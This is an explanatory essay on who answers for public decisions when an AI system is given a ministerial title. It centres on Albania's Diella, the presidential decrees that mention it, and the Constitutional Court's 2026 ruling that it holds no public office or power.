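# Who answers for decisions when an AI system holds public office in name

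## What it means to answer for a public decision

AI office-holding means giving an AI system the title of a public office, whether or not the law treats the system as holding that office. The best-known case is from Albania, which in September 2025 gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system on the state's public services portal. Suppose a construction firm loses a public tender and officials tell it that an AI minister rejected its bid. The owners think the decision was wrong and want to know whom they can question, sue or vote out. The AI minister is poorly suited to answer for the decision in these ways, since it has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. Lawyers and political scientists have long asked who has to explain public decisions, put right the bad ones and take the punishment for them, and most of their answers predate AI.

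### Accountability and its parts

Politicians use "accountable" loosely as a word of praise, close to "honest" or "open". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the word in this loose use to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition that one can check against the facts. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the official or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and the forum is the person or body that questions the actor, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a superior. The relationship counts as accountability when the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

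Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who include possible sanctions in the definition, because an actor who risks nothing is merely supplying information. The sanctions only have to be possible, so a parliament that hears a good explanation and takes no action has still held the minister to account. He deliberately chose the mild word "consequences" because in many countries an ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints, cannot punish anyone but still gets people their money back.

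Transparency falls short of accountability in this sense. A government could publish every score its AI system gave to every bid, and the losing firm would learn a good deal, but nobody would have to defend the scores. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can call an actor to account. Someone who calls an AI minister more accountable than a human one because it cannot take bribes is talking about a virtue, but the losing firm needs a forum that can require someone to defend the scores.

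In a parliamentary democracy, that mechanism runs along a chain. Voters entrust power to members of parliament, who entrust most of it to ministers, who pass much of the work on to civil servants and agencies. (In law, delegation means transferring the exercise of a power to someone else under conditions the law sets.) Officials then answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. Outsiders often cannot tell who did what, because many people handle a draft and its writers move on before the faults show. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes several ways round it. A forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top on everyone's behalf, any member for the acts of the group, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He thinks the last is the fairest for punishment. Courts often pursue the organisation anyway,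 because they then need not work out which official was at fault.

Software increases the number of people involved in a decision, and it can leave an official unable to give a meaningful explanation of it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public servant who ranks job applicants with a rating program. Her managers press her to use it in every case, nobody has trained her in its limits, and she applies it to a post for which it does not work. If a rejected candidate demanded her reasons, she could truthfully reply that she had little time and that the program looked fair and accurate. No reasonable person would find that satisfactory. The candidate may also have no right to question the managers who pushed the program on her, or the company that wrote it. Loi and Spielkamp do not excuse her entirely,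 since handing over the task is still a human act, and they add that many arrangements without computers cause the same problems. A government that hands tender decisions to software has these difficulties whether or not the software carries the title of minister.

### Four questions

"Who is accountable?" runs several things together, and in the cases that matter here they often have different answers. It helps to ask separately:

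- Who had the legal power to decide?
- Who must explain the decision?
- Who must put things right?
- Who can face sanctions for it?

In an ordinary tender, the contracting authority has the power to decide. This is the public body that runs the tender, signs the contract and is the defendant when a bidder complains. It normally has to give its reasons and, if it broke the rules, reconsider the bids or pay compensation. Sanctions, however, may fall on an official who took a bribe or a minister who ignored warnings, or there may be none.

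Legal power comes first on the list because a court reviewing a decision has to know who could lawfully take it before it can settle whether they took it properly. One test in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), published by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, is whether the law clearly defines the powers of public authorities. The Commission also says that the law must regulate any use of AI by public authorities, with effective remedies and rules on accountability and responsibility. It lists the accountability of individual human decision-makers among the premises of the rule of law that technology has affected since 2016. The checklist is a non-binding guide for assessing countries, but it shows what European constitutional lawyers expect to find when they examine how an AI system's output was produced and who is responsible for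 it.

### Ministers and parliaments

Individual ministerial responsibility is a minister's duty to answer to parliament for their department's acts, in serious cases by resigning. In Britain, the standard example, civil servants answer to ministers, and ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do or fail to do (House of Lords Constitution Committee, *The accountability of civil servants*, 2012). The duty began as a convention, an unwritten rule that politicians follow but courts do not enforce. In 1997 both Houses passed resolutions making it a clear parliamentary rule. Yong (2026), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, still finds it the dominant constitutional principle behind the British civil service's work.

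*Ministerial accountability*, from the British think tank the Institute for Government, sets out the convention for ministers. A minister must at least explain what happened and may also have to repair the damage or apologise. When something has gone seriously wrong, people expect a resignation. The distinction matters because most failures go no further than an explanation, repairs or an apology.

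In 1954, an inquiry criticised civil servants over the disposal of government land at Crichel Down, and the Minister of Agriculture, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned. The Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, then told the Commons how ministers should answer for their officials. A minister must defend an official who carried out the minister's explicit order or acted properly within the minister's policy. If an official makes a mistake on a lesser matter, the minister accepts responsibility, promises to correct it and shields the official from public criticism. If an official does something reprehensible without the minister's knowledge, the minister need not defend it but must still tell Parliament what went wrong, because nobody else can. The minister does not automatically have to resign in any of these situations. If an AI system took the official's place, the minister would have the same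 duty to explain but no subordinate to protect or blame.

Collective responsibility is the rule that a cabinet answers to parliament as one body and can fall as one. Its decisions bind every member, including those who argued against them. Bringing down a government is a drastic sanction, and parliaments cannot always use it freely. Under Article 105 of the *Constitution of Albania*, one fifth of the deputies can table a motion of no confidence in the Prime Minister, but the motion must propose a successor, and it passes only if more than half of all members vote to elect that person. A losing bidder has no more hope of seeing a government fall in Britain, where, as the University of London's *In Blunderland* (2013) observed, no administration had resigned over domestic failings in modern times.

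Individual responsibility is also weaker in practice than in the textbooks, even in its most famous example. The Institute for Government describes Dugdale as a minister who resigned over actions by his officials that he knew nothing about. In a footnote, however, the Constitution Committee says that he was personally involved in the land transactions and seemed to have lost the confidence of his own backbenchers. On that account, he may not have resigned for his department's mistakes, although his case is the standard example of a minister doing so.

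Parliament also has little formal power over an individual minister. The Commons can pass a vote of censure or no confidence in a minister if time is found for a debate, but the vote has no formal effect, and the Prime Minister decides whether the minister stays. The October 2025 edition of the UK Government's *Ministerial Code* makes the Prime Minister the "ultimate judge" of ministers' conduct, with a public apology, remedial action or a temporary loss of salary as options short of removal. Much therefore depends on political pressure and the minister's own conscience. Lord Carrington resigned as Foreign Secretary in 1982 over the failure to foresee the invasion of the Falkland Islands, and Estelle Morris left the education department in 2002 after problems with exam marking. The Institute for Government notes that the Prime Minister had not asked for either resignation. Amber Rudd resigned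 as Home Secretary in 2018 because she had inadvertently misled a committee about targets for removing illegal immigrants. It is notable that her fault lay in what she told Parliament, though a handful of cases cannot establish a pattern.

Sometimes officials lose their jobs instead of the minister. After the row over A-level results in England in summer 2020, the chief executive of the exams regulator Ofqual and the top civil servant at the Department for Education both resigned under government pressure, while the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed. These sanctions came before anyone had given Parliament a clear account of what had happened or who was ultimately responsible. Civil servants are badly placed to give that account, because by convention they appear before select committees as representatives of their ministers and cannot publicly answer back.

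Critics also object that the convention is impractical. Margaret Hodge, who then chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, told the Constitution Committee that the Home Office had 28 civil servants when the convention took shape and had since grown to 34,000. She thought it was a mistake to suppose one cabinet minister could be accountable for the actions of so many people. Lord Howard, a former Home Secretary, proposed that ministers should be accountable for everything in their departments, in the sense of answering questions about it, but responsible for only some of it, in the sense of deserving blame.

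The Committee rejected the distinction as a matter of constitutional principle and defended the whole convention. Its best argument was that if a minister could tell Parliament "I did not decide that myself" and say no more, Parliament would learn nothing, and ministers would use the reply when it suited them while taking the credit for whatever went well. "The AI minister decided it" is the same excuse. Hodge's point about numbers is hard to answer if responsibility means guilt, but it has much less force if responsibility means a duty to find out what happened and report it, which is the part of the convention that works.

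### Four kinds of responsibility

Parliament is only one forum, and a losing bidder rarely tries it first. The table sets out the main routes in simplified form; how courts divide the work varies from country to country.

| Kind of responsibility | Forum | Who answers | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Parliament, and voters at elections | A minister or the whole cabinet | Apology, correction, resignation, defeat |
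| Administrative-law | Administrative court or review body | The public body that decided | The court annuls the decision or orders a new one |
| Civil | Civil court, or in some countries an administrative court | Usually the public body | Compensation |
| Criminal | Criminal court | Usually an individual | Fine, prison, loss of office |

Political responsibility is the loosest of these, because a parliament can condemn a lawful decision for being foolish. Courts apply detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous type. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste and recommend redress, but they usually depend on parliament or a minister to enforce anything.

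In *Keeping political and criminal responsibility separate* (2013), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe resolved that voters should judge politicians for their political decisions, and that politicians should face the courts for criminal acts on the same terms as any other citizen. The distinction is hard to draw for "abuse of office", an offence that some countries define so vaguely that a new majority could use it against the old one. The Assembly wants courts to read such provisions narrowly and, where economic interests are involved, to look for further signs such as an intention to profit personally. By that standard, a prime minister who gives an AI system a grand title has taken a political decision, and if it was foolish, the remedy is an election. An official who rigs the system's inputs for money has committed a crime, whatever the system's title.

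The choice of route also settles how much it matters that a machine was involved. Most Western countries let claimants sue public organisations as organisations, in civil and administrative law, and a firm that takes this course need not show which employee or which program made the error. Criminal law is less convenient. When Bovens wrote, only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted the criminal liability of both central and local government, and most European countries gave all public bodies immunity. Prosecutors elsewhere have to find a human being who did something wrong, which is harder when the decisive step took place inside a computer. (Philosophers call a case of harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility a responsibility gap.)

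### Office, holder and legal personality

An office is a position to which the law attaches powers and duties, whoever holds it at the time. When a British minister resigns, the office remains and the Prime Minister considers whom to appoint to it, as the Institute for Government explains. The new minister also takes over answering questions about the department's past decisions. Several of the Constitution Committee's witnesses argued that Parliament gets its fullest answers when current ministers answer for everything their departments have done, including before they took office. A successor can explain and repair a predecessor's decision but does not inherit the predecessor's guilt, so a court cannot imprison the successor for the predecessor's bribe.

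Much of what a state demands of ministers makes sense only for someone with a life outside the office. Under the UK Government's code, ministers must declare their private interests, give up other public appointments and tell the government's lawyers when they become involved in personal litigation. A title, however, can exist without an office. Former British cabinet ministers, for example, may keep the title "Right Honourable" after losing all their powers. So when a government calls an AI system a minister, it is still unclear whether the title comes with an office and, if it does, which human being holds that office.

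Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. People, companies and many public bodies have it, which is why an agency can sign a contract and appear in court under its own name. Legal personality alone does not qualify anyone for office, so a construction company has it but cannot be a minister. Some scholars have proposed extending it to AI systems. Without it, an AI system cannot own anything that a court could seize, and the losing firm has to name somebody else as the defendant.

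## Albania's AI minister: the decrees and what the system does

Albania gave the title of minister to software that its citizens had already been using for eight months. On 19 January 2025 the Prime Minister, Edi Rama, announced on Facebook that a virtual assistant called Diella would help people on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, had built the assistant. It would answer questions by voice and on screen in simple language, and Rama expected it to carry out services for users within a few months, according to *"Diella", Rama presents the new virtual assistant with voice and image* (A2 CNN, 2025). Its avatar was a woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. The face and voice were those of the actor Anila Bisha, who has since sued the government over their use, according to *World's first virtual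 minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026).

Rama's Socialist Party won the general election of 11 May 2025. On 11 September, at a party assembly, he presented Diella as a member of his next government, the first member "not physically present". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2025) reported his promise to entrust Diella with all decisions on public tenders, which would become "100-percent corruption-free". A tender decision commits public money to one firm and rejects the others, so Rama was promising to give software legal power over lucrative contracts.

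### The wording of the decrees

President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees over the next four days. Decree no. 331 of 12 September appointed Rama as Prime Minister. Under Article 2, he is also to "exercise responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry named after Diella, according to the translation in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Decree no. 333 of 15 September appointed the cabinet, called the Council of Ministers. Euronews Albania reported that this decree left Diella out, and the German broadcaster DW also found that Diella was not among the 16 names. But Albanian Times, in *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*, wrote that the decrees created a virtual ministry headed by an AI minister.

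In October 2026, the Constitutional Court refused a request from 39 opposition deputies to strike out the decrees' wording on Diella. According to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the Court's statement identified the passages at issue as Article 2 of decree no. 331 and the second sentence of Article 1, point 1, of decree no. 333. The cabinet list on the Albanian Government's website begins with Rama's name and office, followed by a clause under which he "also assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of Diella's virtual ministry. So the cabinet decree mentions Diella only in the Prime Minister's entry. The 16 ministers listed after him are all human.

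Both passages give something to Rama. Neither appoints Diella to anything, gives it a power, a budget or a task, or mentions tenders. "Establishment" is also an odd word for a minister who has supposedly just taken office, because it implies that somebody still has to set it up. The English versions use "ministry", while the Court, in the reasons quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), wrote of a "virtual minister" and added that it lacked the features of a ministry as well. The responsibility belongs to Rama whichever noun is right.

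The President's office read the first decree in the same way. In a reply printed in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*, it told journalists that Article 2 assigns the Prime Minister "a specific function", on the proposal of the party that won the election. The journalists had also asked about references to Articles 102 and 103 of the Constitution, which cover the powers of the Prime Minister and ministers, and who may become a minister. The office answered that the Prime Minister met the conditions in both articles, but did not try to show that Diella met them.

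According to the wording of the decrees, the President appointed Rama and 16 other people, but not Diella. Rama himself gave Diella the title, so the many accounts that describe Diella as "formally appointed" are wrong. The full title, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, appears on the Albanian Government's web page about Diella but in neither of the two passages. Four of the human ministers are also ministers of state. One of them, Adea Pirdeni, holds the anti-corruption portfolio, which people who read only the headlines might think is Diella's.

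The decrees make clear only one of the four answers, who must explain. Deputies who want to know why Diella exists or why it has gone wrong can ask Rama, and he has accepted this. In a British radio interview covered in *Rama*, another Euronews Albania report, he said that Diella was of course his responsibility, like anything else that spoke through the Prime Minister's channel. But the passages transfer no power over tenders to Rama or to Diella, so a contracting authority that rejected a bid on 11 September still had to defend the rejection on 16 September.

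### What the Constitution requires of a minister

Under Article 95 of Albania's Constitution, the Council of Ministers consists of the Prime Minister, the deputy prime minister and the ministers. To appoint a minister under Article 98, the Prime Minister proposes a candidate, the President issues a decree within seven days, and the Assembly, Albania's parliament, then examines the decree. For a new government, the Prime Minister must also submit the cabinet's programme and composition to the Assembly for approval under Article 97. Article 99 then requires every member of the Council to take an oath before the President.

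Under Article 103, anyone who can stand for the Assembly can become a minister. Article 45 gives the right to stand to citizens aged 18 or over. Diella has no citizenship, and if its age is counted from its launch on the portal, it was less than eight months old when it was appointed.

A minister's duties also presuppose a person. A minister directs the work in their field under their own responsibility and can issue orders and instructions (Article 102), and an act of the Council of Ministers is valid only if the Prime Minister and the minister who proposed it sign it (Article 100). At the ceremony after the Assembly's vote, each of the 16 ministers placed a hand on the Constitution and swore on their honour to carry out their duty "with responsibility". The government's account of the ceremony includes no oath for Diella.

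Albania's institutions have treated these steps as more than a formality. In January 2019 an earlier President, Ilir Meta, refused to appoint Rama's candidate for foreign minister, Gent Cakaj, over security issues. The Constitutional Court later sided with Meta. It held that the Prime Minister, the Assembly and the President share responsibility for appointing ministers, and that an appointment should guarantee that the minister has the qualities the Constitution demands, according to Exit News' *Constitutional Court Upholds President's Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister*. If Begaj had been asked to appoint Diella as an ordinary minister, he would have had to decide whether it was eligible, and it is hard to see how he could have said yes. He did not have to decide because of a clause in the Prime Minister's own entry. Bamir Topi, who was President before Meta, called the move an extravagant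 gesture and said he would have taken it to the Constitutional Court, as Vox News reported in *Bamir Topi* (2025).

### The session of 18 September

The Assembly met on 18 September to vote on the new government and its programme. Rama used part of his speaking time to play a video of the avatar. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports his justification that the presidential decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, so it could speak in the time allotted to him. This was a fair reading of the decree, but it counts against the view that Diella was a minister, since a minister would not need to use the Prime Minister's time.

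The script had the avatar say that it was hurt by people calling it unconstitutional, and promise that Diella had come to help people and would not replace them. Semini (2025) reported its legal argument in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, which was that the Constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The Constitution indeed mentions none of these, but it does mention citizens aged eighteen or over, which is enough to exclude software.

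Opposition deputies protested against the video, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate between government and opposition. Eighty-two Socialist deputies, a majority of the 140-seat Assembly, voted for the cabinet, and the opposition did not vote. The political analyst Andi Bushati called the session unprecedented. Gazment Bardhi, who led the opposition Democratic Party's deputies, described Diella as "a propaganda fantasy" and a façade for the government's daily thefts.

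The opposition shares the blame for the lost debate with the government, because it chose to protest when it could have asked questions. A new Albanian government has to defend its composition at the confidence vote, but nobody used the occasion to ask Rama what his responsibility for Diella's "functioning" included, or what would happen to a firm that lost a contract because of a faulty output. The deputies approved Rama, as Prime Minister with an additional function, and 16 colleagues, but did not vote on Diella as a minister.

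### What the software does on the portal

Diella runs on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce fluent answers. OpenAI makes the models, and Microsoft supplies them through its cloud computing service, Azure. AKSHI's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory added the workflows and scripts that guide how the assistant responds to requests from the public. The system therefore has at least three makers, and only AKSHI is an Albanian public body. On the day of the first decree, a photograph published with CP24's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025) showed one of the people who look after the system, Enio Kaso, head of a department for artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency licensing, presenting the "minister" on a conference call.

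When someone requests a certificate by text or voice, the language model interprets the request and AKSHI's scripts direct the person to the right service. The portal's older systems then look up the records and produce the document. The government's page on Diella credits it with 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and with 36,000 documents that carried its digital seal, an electronic mark of authenticity, though the older systems produced those documents. That is about one document for every 27 interactions. The page does not define an interaction or give the share of answers that were correct.

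The system may well be useful as a help desk, particularly for people who find official websites difficult. Its work there is poor evidence that it could award contracts. A request for a certificate has one right answer, which is already in a register, and a mistake is easy to spot. In a tender, someone has to decide what to buy, how to weigh price against quality, and whether a bidder can deliver, while every firm involved has a financial stake in the outcome.

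In October 2025, at the Berlin Global Dialogue conference, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning 83 further assistants. Tirana Post's *Rama from Berlin* described them as aides that would record parliamentary events and tell politicians what they had missed. Each was to go to a Socialist Party deputy, according to The Business Standard's *Who is Diella?*. An assistant of this kind summarises meetings and has no public power.

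### Tenders: the promise and the record

Rama's first version of Diella's role in procurement was that it would take all the decisions. He soon retreated from this. At the launch of Startup Albania, a platform that was to use AI to process start-ups' applications for grants, he insisted that "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" and that nobody had given it the responsibility to govern. As Euronews Albania put it in *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*, its role was to process data quickly and give immediate answers. In Berlin he again said that the final decision should belong to people. (The English version of his remarks in Tirana Post has him discussing an AI "prosecution system", presumably a slip for procurement, since the two words are similar in Albanian.)

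A year later, both versions were still in circulation. On 10 November 2026, Rama said at the Paris Peace Forum that he aimed to have AI handle public procurement entirely, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. On 17 November, he presented a new model of centralised procurement in Albania. The Centralised Purchasing Operator will help ministries and other institutions plan and run their tenders, with advice from UNOPS, the United Nations agency that handles procurement. Technology is to support every stage of the process, but people will still make the decisions, according to the government's Media and Information Agency's summary in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

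In the same speech he announced a second assistant, "Gjon", which would soon take on some procurement processes. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him as looking forward to the time when Diella and Gjon are "much more" in control of the process. This was fourteen months after he had promised tenders free of corruption.

These statements can be reconciled if software prepares every step of a tender and a person signs at the end. Procurement would then be "entirely" by AI in one sense and a human decision in another. But this arrangement undermines Rama's original promise of tenders that no human can corrupt, which he has advertised along with human decisions. If the person who signs can reject the software's choice, a bidder can still bribe that person. If the person cannot reject it or never does, the software is in effect deciding, and the two decrees do not supply the legal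 basis Albania would need for that.

There is little evidence of what Diella has done in tenders. The Constitutional Court, in the reasons that Zëri quoted, described it as an instrument for processing data in procurement and tender procedures. That suggests a supporting role, but the published extracts name no tender. The government's page on Diella does not mention procurement and refers only to bringing AI into "the most critical sectors of the country". The *New York Times* report that Alfapress republished in January 2026 concluded that nobody could measure how far Diella had reduced corruption. Diella may still have reduced it, but no figure supports the claim of "100%", either for Diella or for the officials it was supposed to replace.

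Much of what a firm would need to know to challenge a tender remains undisclosed. It is unclear which contracting authorities, if any, have used Diella, and at what stage of a tender. The decrees and the official page give no criteria for scoring bids, no error rates and no rule on when an official may overrule the output. They also do not state whether anyone records the system's inputs and outputs. Without such a record, even a conscientious official could struggle to explain why a bid had failed.

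### The arguments for and against the project

Rama's main argument for Diella is speed. He said in the British radio interview that Albania had to make up for decades of lost time and that the government wanted to accelerate its reforms. Albania is also trying to join the European Union, and he wants the country's procurement system to exceed the membership requirements and become a model of excellence. He also told the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026 that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as the Kosovo newspaper Zëri reported in *Rama* (2026). By then he was calling it an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, a more modest term than "minister".

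The government's best argument is that losing firms could check the records of the process page by page. In his speech of 17 November, Rama said he hoped this would lead Albanians to believe that winners had won by right and losers had lost on merit. That would be a real improvement in a country where many people assume that contracts go to friends of the government. It would not require an avatar, however, since a human evaluation committee could publish its records too.

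Some critics accept the aim. Erjon Curraj, writing in *Balkan Insight* a few days after the announcement, thought that standard criteria and digital trails could reduce officials' discretion and strengthen oversight. But he worried about the evaluation of bids, where he expected gaps in accountability, damage to due process and cybersecurity failures. These objections apply to any software that scores bids, whether or not it is called a minister, and the government could answer most of them by publishing how the system works.

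Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, was harsher. Two weeks after the announcement, he observed that Diella was not really part of the government and described Rama as one of many men who had claimed that AI would improve on human politicians. He also warned that putting software in charge of procurement could allow corruption on a new scale, since the people who configure it can be bribed. A corrupt member of an evaluation committee can rig one tender at a time, whereas someone who can alter the scoring rules or the data could tilt every tender in the system, and the results would look impartial. The risk depends on who controls the system, which in Albania is AKSHI. The *New York Times* report that Alfapress republished was largely about accusations of corruption against Diella's creators.

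## The Albanian Constitutional Court's ruling on Diella

After the opposition failed to question Rama about Diella in the Assembly, thirty-nine Democratic Party deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages in the two decrees that make him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The judges considered the request on 26 May 2026, rejected it by a majority on 8 October and published their reasons on 9 November.

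The decrees therefore stay in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reported. But the majority refused to review them, so it never held that they were constitutional. It refused largely because it thought Diella's title had no legal content, finding that Diella is not a minister, has no ministry and holds no public power.

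### What the deputies asked for

According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the deputies' two main complaints were that the President had created a new ministerial structure and that he had given the Prime Minister responsibilities that neither the Constitution nor any law provides for. In their view, he had exceeded his powers, upset the balance between the branches of the state and ignored the rules for appointing ministers.

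The first complaint depends on what Diella is, since a help desk for certificates is not really a ministerial structure. The second concerns only Rama, and even if Diella is ordinary software, it is fair to ask what entitles a President to put a Prime Minister in charge of it by decree.

The majority first had to establish whether it could hear the case, so it did not decide whether either complaint was right. The Court can hear only the kinds of case that the Constitution assigns to it, most of which are listed in Article 131(1). The judges examined three of these, under letters c, ç and e (ç follows c in the Albanian alphabet), according to their October statement, which Epoka e Re reproduced.

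### Letter c: normative acts

Letter c allows the Court to review whether the normative acts of central and local bodies comply with the Constitution and international agreements. A normative act lays down general rules, such as an order that every ministry must use AI in its tenders, whereas an individual act concerns a single person or case, such as a decree that appoints one ambassador. Lawyers call review under letter c abstract, because the judges compare a text with the Constitution and nobody has to show that it has harmed them. That appealed to the deputies, who objected to the decrees on principle and had suffered no loss themselves.

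The majority held that the passages were not normative because they address only the newly appointed Prime Minister and concern an individual legal relationship. The judges accepted that the wording could have a legal effect on Rama, but found that it did not by itself create any powers or structures. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports the second finding as meaning that no new ministry was created.

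Earlier in the year, opposition deputies had won a case about rules that were much more clearly general. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 18, dated 23.02.2026* (2026) concerned a challenge by at least one fifth of the deputies to a decision the Assembly had taken on 16 September 2025, the day after the cabinet decree. According to Alfa Press' *The Constitutional Court annuls the Assembly's decision* (2026), the Court annulled the Assembly's change to the number of its committees because of the hurried procedure and how the meetings had been called. Rules on committees apply to every deputy, including those not yet elected. The clause about Diella is tied to Rama's own appointment, so a future Prime Minister would presumably need a new one.

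However, the number of people a text addresses is a weak test. A decree that set up a real ministry would affect its staff and everyone who dealt with it, even if it named only the person in charge. The majority's case under letter c therefore rests mainly on its other finding, that the clause creates nothing.

### Letter ç: disputes over powers

Under letter ç, the Court settles disputes between branches of the state over which one holds a power. For example, if a President appointed officials whom the Assembly should elect, the Assembly could ask the Court to decide. The deputies alleged that President Begaj had intruded on the powers of the Prime Minister, the Council of Ministers and the Assembly.

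On this point the majority partly agreed with them. It held that a constitutional dispute can exist even if the bodies involved deny that they are in conflict. The judges look at the nature of the powers and at how one body's act affects another's. Begaj, Rama and the Assembly's majority therefore could not rule out a dispute by saying they were content.

The majority found that the 39 deputies could not bring the case under letter ç, which requires an applicant to be a party to the dispute or directly harmed by it. JavaNews reported that the deputies had not identified any constitutional power of their own that the decrees infringed. The power to approve a cabinet belongs to the Assembly as a whole, which had approved this one.

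Groups of deputies can bring such disputes when the power at stake is theirs. The Constitution entitles a quarter of the deputies to demand a parliamentary inquiry, and in the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Vendim nr. 62, datë 01.06.2026* (2026) a group of 38 went to court over their requests for inquiries. The judges backed a committee on elections but refused one on Charles McGonigal, a former FBI agent, because that request did not concern a sufficiently specific matter, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pranimi për ngritjen e Komisionit për Zgjedhjet dhe refuzimi për 'McGonigal'*. In the court's *Vendim nr. 1 datë 23.01.2023* (2023), one tenth of the deputies brought a dispute over powers. The 39 had more than enough members, but they needed to show that the decrees had taken a power from them.

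On the majority's reasoning, a constitutional dispute may exist even though nobody entitled to bring it wants to. The bodies that could most easily bring a dispute about Diella are the ones that gave it its place in the decrees or voted for the government afterwards. Rama had no reason to sue over a clause that suited him, though he is willing to litigate. As Prime Minister, he was the applicant in the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 8, dated 06.02.2026* (2026), with the President and the Assembly as interested parties.

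### Letter e: eligibility for office

Letter e seems the obvious route because it covers whether holders of constitutional offices, including ministers, are eligible, which other posts they may not hold at the same time, and whether their election or appointment is valid. Diella fails the most basic conditions for a minister, including citizenship.

The majority replied that there was no actual office-holder for the court to check, whatever terms the decrees used. In its reasons, published in November and quoted by Zëri from the news agency ATSH, the majority said that Diella is a program without legal capacity. It cannot act independently and has no rights of its own, so the rules on eligibility and incompatible posts do not apply to it. The judges also said that Diella lacks the features of a ministry, which they described as a legal person with an organisational structure, its own assets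 and responsibility for what it does.

The result is odd. If the decree had named a foreigner as the seventeenth minister, the Court could have examined that person's citizenship and found the appointment invalid. Diella has no citizenship either, but the rules on qualifications do not apply to it because it is not a person.

The majority has a good answer to this. A foreigner in the cabinet would vote, sign acts and give orders to officials, and the public would need protection from someone who had no right to do so. According to Alfa Press, the Court reasoned in a separate case about a human minister's suspension that keeping a minister from her functions interferes with the work of the Council of Ministers. If AKSHI switched Diella off, people would have to find their certificates without its help, but the Council of Ministers would still have every member it needs to govern.

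### The principle about technological tools

Before turning to jurisdiction, the judges observed that the case was new and stated as a general principle that the use of AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order under which public bodies exercise their powers and answer for them. The use of a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The judges derived this from the rule of law and from legality, the requirement that public bodies act only within the powers the law gives them.

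In tenders, this principle means that a contracting authority with no power to blacklist firms does not gain that power when a program produces a blacklist. If the law lets it reject incomplete bids, it cannot reject complete ones because software flagged them as suspicious. The decision remains the authority's own even if every score comes from a server at AKSHI. Where the law requires officials to evaluate bids, a program's output cannot replace their evaluation.

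The principle concerns the use of tools and does not settle what the Assembly could do by statute. A law that allowed software to decide certain cases would raise different questions, because the law itself would be the legal basis for those decisions. The principle also does not specify how much thought an official must give to an output before signing it. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it still holds the power to decide, at least on paper.

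### Does the principle bind later courts?

Lawyers distinguish the reasons a court needs for its result from remarks it makes in passing, known as obiter dicta. In common-law countries such as Britain, only those reasons bind later courts. The distinction is less formal in continental legal systems like Albania's, but it still helps in judging how much weight to give a statement. Albanian Constitutional Court decisions are final and take effect on publication in the Official Gazette. The operative part of this decision only rejects a request. It contains no orders, so it does not require the government to stop using the title.

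The general principle looks very much like a remark in passing, because the three findings on jurisdiction would decide the case without it. The clause gives responsibility to Rama and nothing to Diella, so its wording supports the majority's interpretation of the decrees even without the principle. One could argue that the majority still relied on the principle for that interpretation, since no clause can have given Diella powers if tools cannot receive them in this way.

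The result depends more on the finding that Diella is not an office-holder, because the majority needed it to reject the case under letter e. If a contracting authority told a judge that the minister for AI had rejected a bid and that the authority was therefore not responsible, the judge could hardly accept this without contradicting the Constitutional Court. This narrow finding about one program is probably more useful to a losing bidder than the broad principle that made the news.

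The principle will probably still influence later cases. It restates the requirement of legality, which already binds Albanian public bodies, and lower courts now know how the Constitutional Court applies that requirement to AI. A judge who wanted to depart from it would probably struggle to explain convincingly why using a program lets an official exceed the powers the law gave them.

### The dissents

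Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to Zëri, they argued that the passages were unconstitutional and that the Court should have annulled them. Eight judges had sat in the case about parliamentary inquiries three weeks before the Court considered Diella. If the same eight took part here, the vote was six to two.

Press reports of the dissents give only their conclusion, that the passages should be annulled. To reach it, the two judges must have thought that the Court could hear the case on at least one ground. Letter c seems the most promising ground, because a presidential decree that refers to the "establishment" of a virtual minister appears to change the structure of the government, even if it is addressed to one man.

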